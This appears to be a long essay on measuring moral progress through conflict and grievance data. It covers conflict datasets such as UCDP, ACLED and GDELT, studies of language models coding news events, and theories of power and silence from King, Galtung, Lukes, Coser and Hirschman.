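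A list of problems can also be manipulated. Koertge imagines two people in a madhouse, one of whom wants to know why he is Napoleon. The other gives him an explanation he likes, and they move on to why he has no white horse. By their own standards, they solve one problem after another. Laudan replies that his account requires people to use the best available standards, and that at any given time some standards are better supported than others. That is a fair reply about science, but a government judged by its total of solved problems can do something similar with real problems. It can require a new permit, let applications pile up, and take credit for clearing the backlog. Laudan's subtraction would cancel the gain only if someone had recorded the backlog as a problem the government created.

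Mellor sensibly suggests judging how good a solution is separately from how much the problem matters. Newton's theory explains falling bodies equally well whether or not anyone is interested in them. An AI system could likewise report that the average wait for a trial had fallen from two years to six months and that women's employment had risen. It would not need a common scale for the two changes, because it would leave the public to decide how much one mattered compared with the other.

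### Symptoms and causes

Roth considers the objection that a problem has no definite scope. People can describe the same problem narrowly or broadly, and a change may resolve it under one description but not the other. For example, Liszka observes that homeless shelters get people off the streets at night without dealing with why they have no homes.

Her reply compares ethics with medicine, where a patient's problem may be a symptom or the underlying cause. Someone with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and trouble breathing. A doctor who brings down the fever has solved a real problem, even though the infection remains, and there are still facts about whether the patient is getting better. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that differences in scope make moral progress a matter of taste.

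It also suggests grouping troubles by cause and counting each cause once. The patient then has one problem instead of four. In the example of the two reforms, schools, employers and colleagues may all have excluded women because they believed women belonged at home. Streets may have been dangerous because slow courts left violent offenders free for years. Each reform would then have solved one problem, and the score would be 1 to 1.

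The tie soon breaks down when the causes are examined. Slow courts may also have let harassers go unpunished, in which case harassment has a cause on each side. The belief that women belonged at home had causes too, perhaps in religious teaching or in the way families divided their work, so somebody has to decide how far back to trace them.

Doctors can often stop looking for causes once they find an infection, because they know how it produces the symptoms and have drugs that act on it. But damp housing may also have made the patient more likely to fall ill, and a city official with money for repairs could reasonably say that the housing is the problem. The doctor and the official may agree about every fact but choose different scopes because they can do different things about the illness. A program that searched for causes would also need a scope, and better data would not determine it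 unless someone had specified the program's purpose.

Officials can compare deaths from heart disease and lung cancer because they use a shared classification and assign each death to one underlying cause. Researchers could write a similar classification for social problems, and an AI system could use it to sort millions of complaints far more consistently than a team of clerks could. The totals would be reliable, meaning that a second run would give much the same result. This consistency would not make the totals valid, because the people who wrote the classification would already have decided whether to count women's exclusion as one problem or three.

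Roth's reply therefore explains how problems can differ in scope and still be real, but it does not give a program a rule for choosing the scope, and her theory was never meant to supply one. She treats finding an adequate conception of the problem as part of resolving it, so people would still be working out what to count while they were solving it.

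## How is conflict measured, and how much of the work can AI do?

Researchers who study political violence have written rules for what counts as one incident, and they use them to turn news reports into event data. On the cost reading of Kitcher's theory, these data are an obvious place for an AI system to start, because they show where quarrels have turned into riots or killing.

### From a news report to a record

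Suppose a news agency reports that rebels ambushed an army patrol on a mountain road. The army says four soldiers died, villagers who saw the bodies say seven, and a rebel spokesman claims forty. A researcher, or coder, decides whether the dataset covers such incidents and whether a second article about a nearby ambush describes the same one. She then identifies the two sides, chooses an event type from a fixed list, finds the road on a map, and enters the date and the number of deaths.

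She makes these choices by following a manual called a codebook. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) sets out the rules of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project. UCDP's coders record three death counts: the most conservative one in the sources, the highest reliable one, and the one they trust most. For the ambush, the low count would be four. The high count would probably be seven, because coders try to leave out unreasonable claims. They also record how precisely they know the location and who first gave the information, such as the police or an eyewitness.

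Small differences in wording can change the event type. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on hunger strike in prison. Under the codebook used in the paper, announcing the strike is a threat and carrying it out is a protest. Ending it after negotiations is yielding, which the codebook groups with cooperation. Reports of all three would contain the words "hunger strike", so a keyword search would confuse them.

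### What three datasets count

UCDP defines an event as an incident in which a government or an organized group uses armed force and at least one person dies as a direct result. The weapon can be a rifle, a stick or a stone. UCDP sorts this violence into three categories. In a state-based conflict, a government fights an opponent over territory or over who governs. In a non-state conflict, two armed groups, such as drug cartels, fight each other. In one-sided violence, a government or a formally organized group kills unarmed civilians. Each category requires at least 25 deaths in a calendar year. Violent protests by loosely organized civilians don't fit any of these categories, so Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, introduced a separate UCDP dataset for them, also with a cutoff of 25 casualties a year.

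ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, is a non-profit organization that records peaceful protests as well as violence and sets no minimum number of deaths. According to *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 researchers compile its data from news media, aid groups, local partners and social media in roughly 100 languages. They publish new data every week and recorded 344,116 events from January 2024 through January 2025. Many of these would not count as events for UCDP. At least half of the 52,793 African ACLED events examined in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) involved no deaths.

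GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, uses software instead of human coders. According to Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, it records who did what to whom and scores each type of event from −10 to +10 for its expected effect on a country's stability, with the most hostile events scoring lowest. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, warns that a single news event can produce several rows, one for each pair of actors and each event code. Rows therefore far outnumber even the articles, and a sudden rise in rows may only mean that more journalists are covering the same fighting.

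| | UCDP | ACLED | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Killings in organized violence | Political violence and protest | Friendly and hostile political acts in the news |
| Minimum deaths | One for an event, 25 in a year for a conflict | None | None |
| Who does the coding | Researchers | Researchers | Software |
| Main sources | News and specialized reports | News, aid groups, local partners, social media | News, mostly in English |

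The latest annual totals, from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), are for 2025. UCDP counted 65 state-based conflicts that year, the most since its series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year, and eight were between states. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. One-sided violence killed about 76,500 of them, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Non-state conflicts killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

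Counting conflicts and counting deaths can give very different results. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025, but it was one of 65 conflicts, so ending it would reduce the number of conflicts by only one. Ending thirty conflicts with 30 deaths each would almost halve the number of conflicts but reduce total deaths by less than half of one per cent.

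Totals can also change after publication. In 2025 Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg put deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000. A year later, OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gave UCDP's figure for 2024 as 187,000, which suggests that coders had learned of more deaths. The rise in deaths in 2025 is about 53 per cent if measured from the earlier figure and 31 per cent if measured from the later one. People who use UCDP data can also report different totals for the same year. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) cites UCDP for a figure of more than 255,000 deaths in 2025.

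### How one death can create a conflict

Suppose that fighting between a government and a rebel group has killed 24 people that year by the evening of 31 December. An hour before midnight, the rebels ambush a patrol and kill one soldier. His death is the 25th, so UCDP counts an armed conflict for that year. If the rebels had attacked two hours later and then made peace, the same 25 people would have died, but 24 of the deaths would have fallen in the old year and one in the new. UCDP would then have counted no conflict in either year.

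The soldier's death also affects the records of other years. Once a pair of opponents reaches 25 deaths in any year, UCDP's event dataset includes all their deadly clashes, even those from years with fewer deaths. The Ugandan government and a rebel group called UNRF II reached 25 deaths only in 1997. The current dataset also includes their clashes from 1996 and 1998, but the first two versions left them out. The current version therefore shows more violence in Uganda in 1996 than the first two did, solely because the rule changed.

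UCDP treats a conflict as active only if fighting between at least one pair of opponents causes 25 or more battle-related deaths in the year. If a government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in each fight, UCDP therefore records no active conflict, despite the 40 deaths. If the two groups merged, the same fighting would count as an active conflict.

Our World in Data notes that some other datasets require 500 or 1,000 deaths, while others include disputes between states in which nobody died. A threshold of 25 is arbitrary, but having a threshold is useful because journalists are more likely to miss small incidents than large ones. A count that includes every scuffle therefore depends heavily on how many journalists are nearby. A higher threshold makes countries easier to compare but leaves out more conflict.

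A fixed number also is not adjusted for population. Twenty-five deaths a year is more than 6 per 100,000 inhabitants in a country of 400,000 people, but about 0.002 per 100,000 in a country of 1.4 billion.

### Killings and lawsuits outside war

Most quarrels involve no army or rebel group. The usual measure of deadly violence outside war is the homicide rate, the number of unlawful intentional killings per 100,000 people in a year. Homicide rates are easier to compare across countries than assault rates, because a killing usually leaves a body and a death certificate, while many assault victims never report the attack.

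The homicide rate leaves out violence that victims survive, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to how people treat one another. Suppose a city has 100 serious stabbings a year and 20 of the victims die. If a new trauma unit cuts deaths to 10, the number of stabbing homicides halves even though the number of stabbings hasn't changed. The rate can also miss people who disappear, and killings by police or soldiers that officials classify as lawful.

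The litigation rate, the number of civil cases filed per 1,000 inhabitants, covers disputes that seldom turn violent, such as those over rent, debts, divorce and boundaries. It leaves out people who settle privately, give up, or can't afford a lawyer. If 100 of 1,000 tenants in disputes with their landlords sue, a cut in court fees might raise that to 300, tripling the number of these lawsuits without any new disputes. A lender can also push the rate up by suing thousands of customers over small debts. A class action counts as one case even if it combines thousands of complaints.

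The litigation rate is therefore a poor measure of how much people quarrel. It is a better measure of the effort a society spends on settling quarrels, which is also a social cost in Kitcher's sense. But it has to be read alongside the length and expense of cases, since one long inheritance dispute can take up more of a court's time than fifty claims over unpaid bills.

### How well do language models code events?

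Human coders are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can do their work. Semnani and colleagues at Stanford, Northwestern and ACLED built a test called LEMONADE from ACLED's records. It contains 39,786 news articles in 20 languages, each with one main event classified as one of 25 types. A system has to identify the type of event, fill in details such as the number of deaths, and match the people and groups involved to a database of 10,707 names.

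They compared GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, with smaller models that they trained on part of the data. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a system finds most of the right answers and adds few wrong ones.

| Task | GPT-4o | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| Details other than people and groups | 84.6 | 89.0 |
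| People and groups involved | 45.7 | 82.7 |
| Whole record | 58.3 | 78.4 |

The trained model scored 12.6 on people and groups that were absent from the training data, compared with 20.0 for GPT-4o, and even the best system reached only 30.4. This is a serious weakness for an indicator of conflict, because new rebel groups and protest movements are often the first sign that something has gone wrong.

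Average scores can also make a system look better than it is. Nearly all the Korean articles were about peaceful protests, so a program that always answered "peaceful protest" would have scored 98.8 for identifying the type of event. The best trained model scored 99.6. The Burmese and Somali articles covered more varied events and were much harder. The best scores for details in these languages were about 77, compared with 98 in Italian.

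Human coders also make mistakes, though apparently not many. ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly chosen events against the codebook and found 5 with the wrong type, 12 with an inaccurate location, 32 with a person or group missing and 30 with other problems. Fewer than 1 per cent of the individual labels were wrong. These results can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because the models saw one article, while ACLED's researchers can consult several sources and each record goes through three rounds of review. The check also covered only events already in the dataset, so it could not show how many ACLED had missed.

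Models can also make mistakes that favour one side. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) took 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, half involving state forces, and used six models to sort them into six categories. They had trained two of the models on 81,104 African events. The other four were small general-purpose models (Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B). The general-purpose models matched ACLED's category for 62 to 70 per cent of the events in Cameroon and 65 to 79 per cent in Nigeria, while the specially trained models matched it for 94 to 97 per cent.

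Many of the general models' errors went in the same direction. In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles as attacks on civilians but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. An indicator built on its answers would make the fighting look more one-sided than ACLED's coders thought it was. The trained models each made only one or two such errors.

Muki and Owolabi also report that in Nigeria, Llama was 36 percentage points less likely to choose "violence against civilians" when state forces were involved. This figure alone does not prove bias, because an accurate coder would also show a gap if soldiers mostly fight battles while rebels more often raid villages, and the trained models had gaps of about 31 points. A fairer test uses only events that ACLED had classified as attacks on civilians. Mistral recognized attacks by state forces 22.5 points less often than those by other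 groups, an error that would hide abuses by the people with the most power. Even one of the trained models had a gap of 6.6 points.

Loaded language also changed some labels. When Muki and Owolabi added the word "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events, the models changed their label in 21 per cent of 114 trials, compared with 4 per cent after a neutral change. Adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon changed the label in four of only six trials. Some changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. But a government or rebel group that learned which words affected the labels could use those words in its press releases.

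He and colleagues tested whether models follow the codebook. They gave 1,033 examples to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each example had the two parties marked, and the models had to classify what one had done to the other. Given only the names of 15 categories, the models averaged an F1 score of 46. Short definitions raised it to 57, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 63. An older system that experts had designed for this task scored 82.

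The researchers then changed only the order of the entries in the fuller codebook. The models gave a different answer for 21 per cent of a sample of 312 examples, yet their overall accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the instability. A national total might change little because the errors partly cancel out, but the figures for a small town or a minority group could change a lot.

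All three studies used small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do considerably better. The tests also left out parts of the real job. Muki and Owolabi gave the models ACLED's own event descriptions, which researchers write after finding an event and combining the reports about it. He and colleagues marked the two parties in advance, and each article in LEMONADE came with one main event to find. None of the studies tested whether a model can tell that ten articles describe the same ambush, and a system that gets this wrong could count it ten times.

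### Reports that come late or never

Even perfect coders can record an event only after information about it reaches them. Razakason and colleagues measured how long events take to enter ACLED's dataset by downloading it every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 and noting when each African event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks, about 84 per cent within 20 weeks, and about 90 per cent within 100 weeks. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the dataset contained 445 events at the end of that month and 870 by December.

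Delays of this size can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose an earlier, fully reported week had 800 events. An AI system that took the first figure for June as final would report a 44 per cent fall, when violence and protest had risen by 9 per cent.

A system can partly correct for reporting delays with nowcasting, which epidemiologists used to estimate COVID-19 infections before all the reports had arrived. If about half of a week's events usually appear within two weeks, doubling the early count of 445 gives 890, which is close to the later figure. But the right multiplier varies by place. In Sudan many events appeared in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon reporting was most likely around the thirteenth week. Events tended to appear sooner if they involved more deaths, or if they happened in democracies or in countries with less government censorship. Sometimes old events arrive all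 at once. On one day in January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, all from one source.

Surprisingly, events appeared sooner where journalists censored themselves more. Razakason and colleagues suggest that some information in such places never comes out. Their study could measure delay only for events that eventually appeared, so a country where journalists report an incident immediately or never would seem to have very prompt reporting.

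Davenport and Ball looked for the missing events by comparing accounts of state terror in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995 from newspapers, human rights groups and eyewitness interviews, as Razakason and colleagues recount. Newspapers concentrated on the cities and underreported violence in the countryside, where many of the eyewitnesses lived. Human rights groups emphasized events with many victims.

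New technology can also change what gets reported. Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage and argued that phones helped armed groups coordinate. Weidmann replied that phones also help witnesses reach journalists, so they might have increased reporting rather than violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach then looked only at high-casualty events, which are likely to make the news even without phones, and still found the effect. Their answer is fairly convincing for deadly attacks but less reassuring about protests and minor clashes, which make up much of ACLED's data.

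UCDP's totals are probably too low for similar reasons. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, surveyed UCDP's coders to estimate how far recorded deaths fall short. They argued in a 2024 version of the paper that UCDP's strict rules for including an event most likely make it undercount deaths. Coders know their sources well, but their estimates are judgements about deaths they could not document.

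To compare news volume with conflict in 22 countries, Nemkova divided the number of GDELT articles, mostly in English, by the number of ACLED events from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but only 4.2 per event, because it also had the most events of the 22 countries. The real differences between countries may be larger, since ACLED misses more events in places with few journalists.

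Nemkova's next experiment suggests that language models cannot fill such gaps from what they learned in training. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o received only a country's name and the dates, and had to predict whether deaths there would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level over the next 30 days. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases, but only 53 occurred. In the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted a rise, so it missed all five that occurred.

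Nobody could forecast well from a country's name and a date, so these results mainly show the models' assumptions about each country. When Nemkova added event counts for the previous three months, overall F1 scores fell from 37 to 25 for Llama and from 33 to 17 for GPT-4o. A simple statistical formula scored 40 using eleven facts about recent violence, without information identifying the country. An AI system that measures conflict should therefore leave a gap where it has no reports, rather than fill it with a model's assumptions about the country.

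### What software can take over

Language models can already do much of the reading. They can search for relevant articles, translate them, and draft a record with the date, place and number of deaths. Semnani and colleagues think the best models could add to human monitoring in many languages but not replace it. People still need to check new groups, possible attacks on civilians by state forces, and languages the models handle poorly. They should also check a random sample of everything else, as ACLED's quality team did.

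Automation makes it easier to keep a long series consistent. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, runs a dashboard that takes events from one dataset up to the end of 2023 and from another since then (HCSS, *GINA Information Methodological Notes*, 2026). A change in early 2024 may therefore reflect a real change in events or just the switch in datasets. A team that used a language model could avoid this problem by running any new version of the model on the old articles too, a task that would take human coders years.

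Better coding cannot make up for missing reports, however. If we leave aside false reports, then roughly:

Recorded events = actual events × share reported × share coded correctly

Suppose two regions each have 1,000 violent incidents. Journalists report 80 per cent of those in the first region and 20 per cent in the second, and a model codes 90 per cent of the reports correctly. The dataset will contain 720 events from the first region and 180 from the second. With a perfect model it would contain 800 and 200, and the first region would still look four times as violent. A better model lowers that ratio only if the old one had a higher error rate in the second region, as it might if the reports there were in a language it handled less well, such as Burmese.

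Researchers can sometimes estimate how many deaths went unrecorded by comparing independent lists of the dead. If a hospital lists 100 people killed in a town, a human rights group lists 80, and 40 names are on both, then the hospital's list includes half of the group's names. If it also includes half of all the dead, there were about 200. The method fails when the same deaths are likely to be missing from every list, for example because they happened in villages that neither organization could reach.

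Better coding also cannot determine which events belong in the data. The peaceful protests that make up nearly all of ACLED's Korean-language events would not appear in UCDP's data, because nobody died in them. Even if both datasets were free of errors, someone would still have to decide whether a peaceful march is a sign of moral trouble.

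## Do less conflict and fewer complaints show that problems have been solved?

Few people protest where the police shoot protesters. If the shootings stop, protests become more common, and a program that counts every protest as a sign of trouble will report that the country is getting worse. We can therefore learn little from a count of conflicts or complaints unless we know how readily people express their problems.

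A simple model takes this into account:

Recorded conflict = unresolved problems × chance that people voice each one × chance that someone records it

Voicing a problem means publicly acting on it in any way, from signing a petition to rioting. Suppose a society has 100 unresolved problems. People voice one in five, and journalists or officials record half of those, so the data contain 10 conflicts. The government could start jailing protesters, which would reduce the share of problems people voice to one in twenty. Or it could solve half the problems, stop punishing protest, and let newspapers print what they like.

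| | Unresolved problems | Chance voiced | Chance recorded | Recorded conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| After repression | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After reform | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16 |

Repression seems to have reduced conflict by 75 per cent without solving any problems, while reform halved the number of problems but seems to have made matters 60 per cent worse.

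The model is crude because it assumes that each voiced problem produces one conflict, and it ignores the new problems that repression creates, such as families with a parent in prison. But it does show that a falling count is good evidence when the chances of voicing and recording have stayed about the same. A drop in strikes between two ordinary years is probably good evidence of fewer problems, but a drop in the year after a coup may not be.

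### Peace without justice

In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail for leading demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. White clergymen had called the protests unwise and untimely. King (1963) replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that white moderates cared more about order than justice. He contrasted a negative peace, which is merely a lack of tension, with a positive peace, in which people have justice. He argued that protesters brought existing tension into the open, where people could deal with it.

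King's account of the months before the protests shows that demonstrations can stop while the problem remains. In September 1962 Birmingham's merchants promised to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores, and Black leaders agreed to stop demonstrating. A few signs came down but soon went back up, and the rest stayed up. The campaigners then delayed their protests twice more to keep them out of a mayoral election. A program counting demonstrations would have recorded a long calm in what King called probably the most thoroughly segregated city in the country.

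The calm ended across the region. The Southern Regional Council's *Civil Rights* (1963), a year-end summary, estimated 930 public demonstrations in at least 115 southern cities that year. Police arrested more than 20,000 demonstrators, ten people died in circumstances directly related to racial protests, and there were 35 known bombings. A dataset like ACLED, which includes peaceful protests, would have shown a surge of conflict. UCDP would have recorded no armed conflict, because ten deaths fall short of its threshold of 25.

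Neither result would have shown the other changes under way. The Council also found some progress towards integration in an estimated 186 localities, and committees of Black and white residents were at work in 102 of them. The figures don't show how many of these places had seen demonstrations, so they can't prove that protest caused the changes. But the protests were part of the events that, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, culminated in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act opened transport and public accommodations to people of all races.

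Wasow (2020) provides better evidence about cause in *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 per cent more of the vote, and these protests moved news coverage and speeches in Congress towards civil rights. Violence started by protesters moved attention towards law and order, and probably shifted 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans in 1968. Two protests can therefore have opposite effects on a society even though each adds one to a count.

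In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined negative peace as the absence of personal violence and positive peace as the absence of structural violence. He counted as violence whatever keeps people's bodily and mental condition below what it could be. Personal violence has someone who commits it, while structural violence is built into how a society distributes power and resources, so there may be nobody to accuse. For example, a husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance are a case of structural violence.

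On this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, since nobody could have prevented it, but the same death today is. If 50 people in a district die of tuberculosis and existing medicine could have saved 45, those 45 deaths count as structural violence, even if the district has not had a protest in years. Galtung thought researchers could estimate such losses for whole countries by asking how long people would live if societies spent their resources on health and shared them equally. He did not want politicians to act on the totals alone, partly because any reduction in violence, however small, would satisfy a rule of reducing it.

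It is hard to decide what people could have been. Galtung admits that this is highly problematic beyond physical health. He counts a lack of literacy as violence but not a lack of Christianity, because nearly everyone values literacy and many people reject Christianity. He calls this reliance on consensus unsatisfactory, and it is, because if a society agreed that girls need no schooling, their lack of schooling would not count as violence.

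Galtung worried equally about research that looks only at personal violence and research that looks only at injustice. The first leads researchers to accept societies that keep order by force, where suppressed violence can later break out. The second leads them to accept killing as a way to end injustice, and the aftermath of violent revolutions suggests that the toll keeps rising. An indicator of moral progress would need to measure both personal violence and injustice, and Galtung saw no general way to rank one above the other.

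### Power and silence

King noticed that some Black southerners were so worn down by oppression that they had adjusted to segregation. The political theorist Steven Lukes built a theory of power around cases like this. *Power* (Lukes 2021, first published in 1974) describes three views of how one group dominates another. On the simplest view, the powerful win open disputes. On the second, they also keep some disputes from starting, for example by refusing to put a complaint on the agenda. Political scientists who held this view looked for hidden grievances, and if they found none, they had to assume that people agreed with the way things were.

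Lukes thinks it is a mistake to treat the absence of grievances as consent, because this rules out by definition the possibility that the consent was manipulated. In his view, the most effective use of power is to stop people from forming grievances at all, by shaping what they believe and want. They may see no alternative to their position, think it natural, or value it as God's will.

His student John Gaventa tested the idea in a poor mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where outside companies controlled the land. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) recalls that he wanted to know why such glaring inequality produced so little rebellion. He concluded that the local elite had won the important decisions, then kept threatening issues out of politics, and over time taught people to accept and even defend an unjust order.

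The political scientist James Scott objected that Gaventa had probably missed much of the resistance, because people hide it from researchers as well as from the powerful. Drawing on studies of slavery, serfdom and prisons, Scott argues more generally that dominated people act out consent in public and voice their dissent in private, for instance in religious life (summarized in Lukes 2012). Gaventa has largely accepted the criticism. In *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), he reports dozens of examples of organizing in the valley that he had not observed earlier or that had emerged since.

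The disagreement matters for measurement, because the chance that people voice a problem is really two chances multiplied together:

Chance voiced = chance that people see the problem as a wrong × chance that they speak up if they do

Suppose two countries each have 100 problems, and people in each voice 5 of them. In the first country, people recognize 50 of the problems as wrongs but are too afraid to voice the other 45. In the second, they recognize only 10 and voice half of them. The two countries' conflict data would look the same. A confidential survey that everyone answered honestly would find 50 grievances in the first country and 10 in the second. It would therefore correct for fear, but not for the kind of power that worries Lukes, which keeps people from recognizing problems as wrongs.

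If Scott is right, most silent societies resemble the first country, and the evidence is in private conversations, jokes and songs. An AI system could search messages for it. But people who knew a machine was reading their messages would have another reason to keep quiet, and a government could use the results to find its critics. The search would also fail in the second country, where there is little to find.

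Research can create grievances, or at least lead people to voice them. Gaventa notes that the valley's first two community organizing groups grew out of activist research on who owned the land. Publishing an indicator of unequal ownership could also lead people to organize, which would raise a count of conflicts.

Lukes argues that we can tell when contented people are being wronged, because they have real interests, which they may not recognize, and claims about these interests can be tested against evidence. The philosopher David West, quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013), thinks this lets an observer justify paternalism, replacing one power over people with another in the name of setting them free. The objection has some force against overruling people's choices, but less against declining to record their silence as agreement, which an indicator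 can do by recording "no information" instead.

### When conflict helps

Some sociologists argue that conflict can benefit a society. Coser (1956) writes in *The Functions of Social Conflict* that open disputes let groups adjust their rules and the balance of power before resentment builds up. In his view, a rigid system that suppresses these disputes loses "a useful warning signal" and makes a catastrophic breakdown more likely.

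The three-factor model can show the effect over time. Suppose two societies each start with 100 problems, no new ones arise, and each year officials solve half of those that people voice. If people in the open society voice 40 per cent of the remaining problems each year and people in the other voice 5 per cent, about 33 problems remain in the open society after five years and about 88 in the other. With the recording rates used earlier, the open society would still have more than five times as much recorded conflict in the fifth year, 13.1 against 2.3.

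This good result depends on officials who respond. Coser describes "safety-valve" institutions, which let people release their anger without changing what caused it. A hotline that recorded many complaints but never acted on them would be one. A designer who took complaints as a sign of health would give it a high score, though what happened after each complaint is better evidence.

Coser also argues that conflict is most likely to tear a group apart when opponents no longer share the values on which their society rests, or when every quarrel divides people along the same line. If workers and employers argue about pay, while Catholics and Protestants argue about schools, many people will be allies in one dispute and opponents in the other, which limits how bitter either becomes. A program with data on who took part in each dispute could measure how often opponents in one are allies in another,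 which would be more informative than the number of disputes.

*A Self-Subversive Temperament* (Ferraton and Frobert, 2014) explains that the economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar line between conflicts over getting more or less of something and conflicts over either-or questions. People who bargain over wages learn to compromise because they can split the difference, but rival claims of religion, language or ethnicity often can't be split. Hirschman thought market democracies hold together partly because they steadily produce conflicts of the more-or-less kind.

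The civil rights movement fits this scheme badly. It divided people along racial lines, and a lunch counter either serves Black customers or refuses them, so a program that sorted disputes by Hirschman's rule in 1963 would have classed the movement as dangerous. Yet the conflict led to reform. Coser's account fits better, because King appealed to constitutional rights that his opponents also claimed to respect.

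Hirschman also offers an explanation for silence other than fear or contentment. Dissatisfied people can complain, which he calls voice, or leave, which he calls exit. A landlord whose unhappiest tenants have all moved away receives few complaints. Hirschman at first thought that more exit meant less voice, but he changed his mind after 1989 in East Germany. *In praise of possibility* (Alacevich, 2021) describes how so many people privately decided to flee that they met in crowds at stations, embassies and borders, and how the exodus strengthened protest at home. Emigration figures are therefore useful alongside protest counts, although a rise in one does not show whether the other will rise or fall.

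### How researchers measure grievances

Opinion surveys are the most direct method, but people may lie if they fear the government will see their answers. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own view on a sensitive statement. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus the sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

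*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used this method in an online survey in China and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than when people were asked directly. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller gap in Russia. It estimated Putin's support in early 2015 at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the direct answer, and some of that gap may have come from respondents undercounting on the longer list. Fear distorts some surveys more than others, so no single correction will work for all countries. The Chinese figures also leave out people who are not online, and most surveys leave out people in prisons and hostels.

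Legal-needs surveys ask people whether certain things have happened to them, such as an eviction, an unpaid wage or a dispute over a debt, rather than whether they have been wronged. *Global Insights on Access to Justice* (2019), a survey of people in 101 countries by the non-profit World Justice Project, found that about 49 per cent had had at least one legal problem in the previous two years. Of these, 29 per cent sought any advice and 17 per cent took the matter to a court or another third party, so court records would miss most of the problems.

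The approach also picks up some wrongs that people do not think of as wrongs. For *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, Sandefur (2014) asked residents of a US city to describe problems of this kind. They called only 9 per cent of the problems legal and described more than half as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan. Lukes gives almost the same reasons why grievances fail to form. But someone has to write the list of events, and a survey will miss any type of problem left off it.

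Complaint records are plentiful, up to date and cheap to collect, but they over-represent people who expect an answer. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared calls to the complaints line in Kansas City, Missouri, with street inspections and a survey of residents. Low-income and minority neighbourhoods had greater needs but were less likely to report bad streets and minor nuisances. A city that sent repair crews wherever its program found the most complaints would neglect these neighbourhoods further.

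Other researchers record whether a group is shut out of power rather than how its members feel. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset uses expert judgements to classify ethnic groups by their access to national government, from monopoly down to active discrimination. Using these data, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) found in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* that excluded groups were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. This supports the idea that exclusion causes grievances, and the measure of exclusion does not depend on anyone complaining. But the dataset covers a group only if some political actor claims to represent it or the state discriminates against it politically. It may therefore miss a group that has no such representative and is mistreated mainly by employers or landlords. Because it classifies only ethnic groups, it also does not cover women or the poor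 as groups.

Language models make it possible to sort millions of complaints written in people's own words by what went wrong and who was responsible, including problems that no form has a box for. But people now use the same models to write complaints. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 these models had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies. If writing a complaint takes two minutes instead of an hour, more people will send one, and the total will rise even if banks behave as before. The models also reduce differences in wording that a program might have used to judge how upset somebody was.

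### Learning to want less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences as desires that shrink to fit what seems possible, without the person noticing or choosing the change. His example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A monk who deliberately trains himself out of wanting luxuries does not have an adaptive preference in this sense, because he chose the change.

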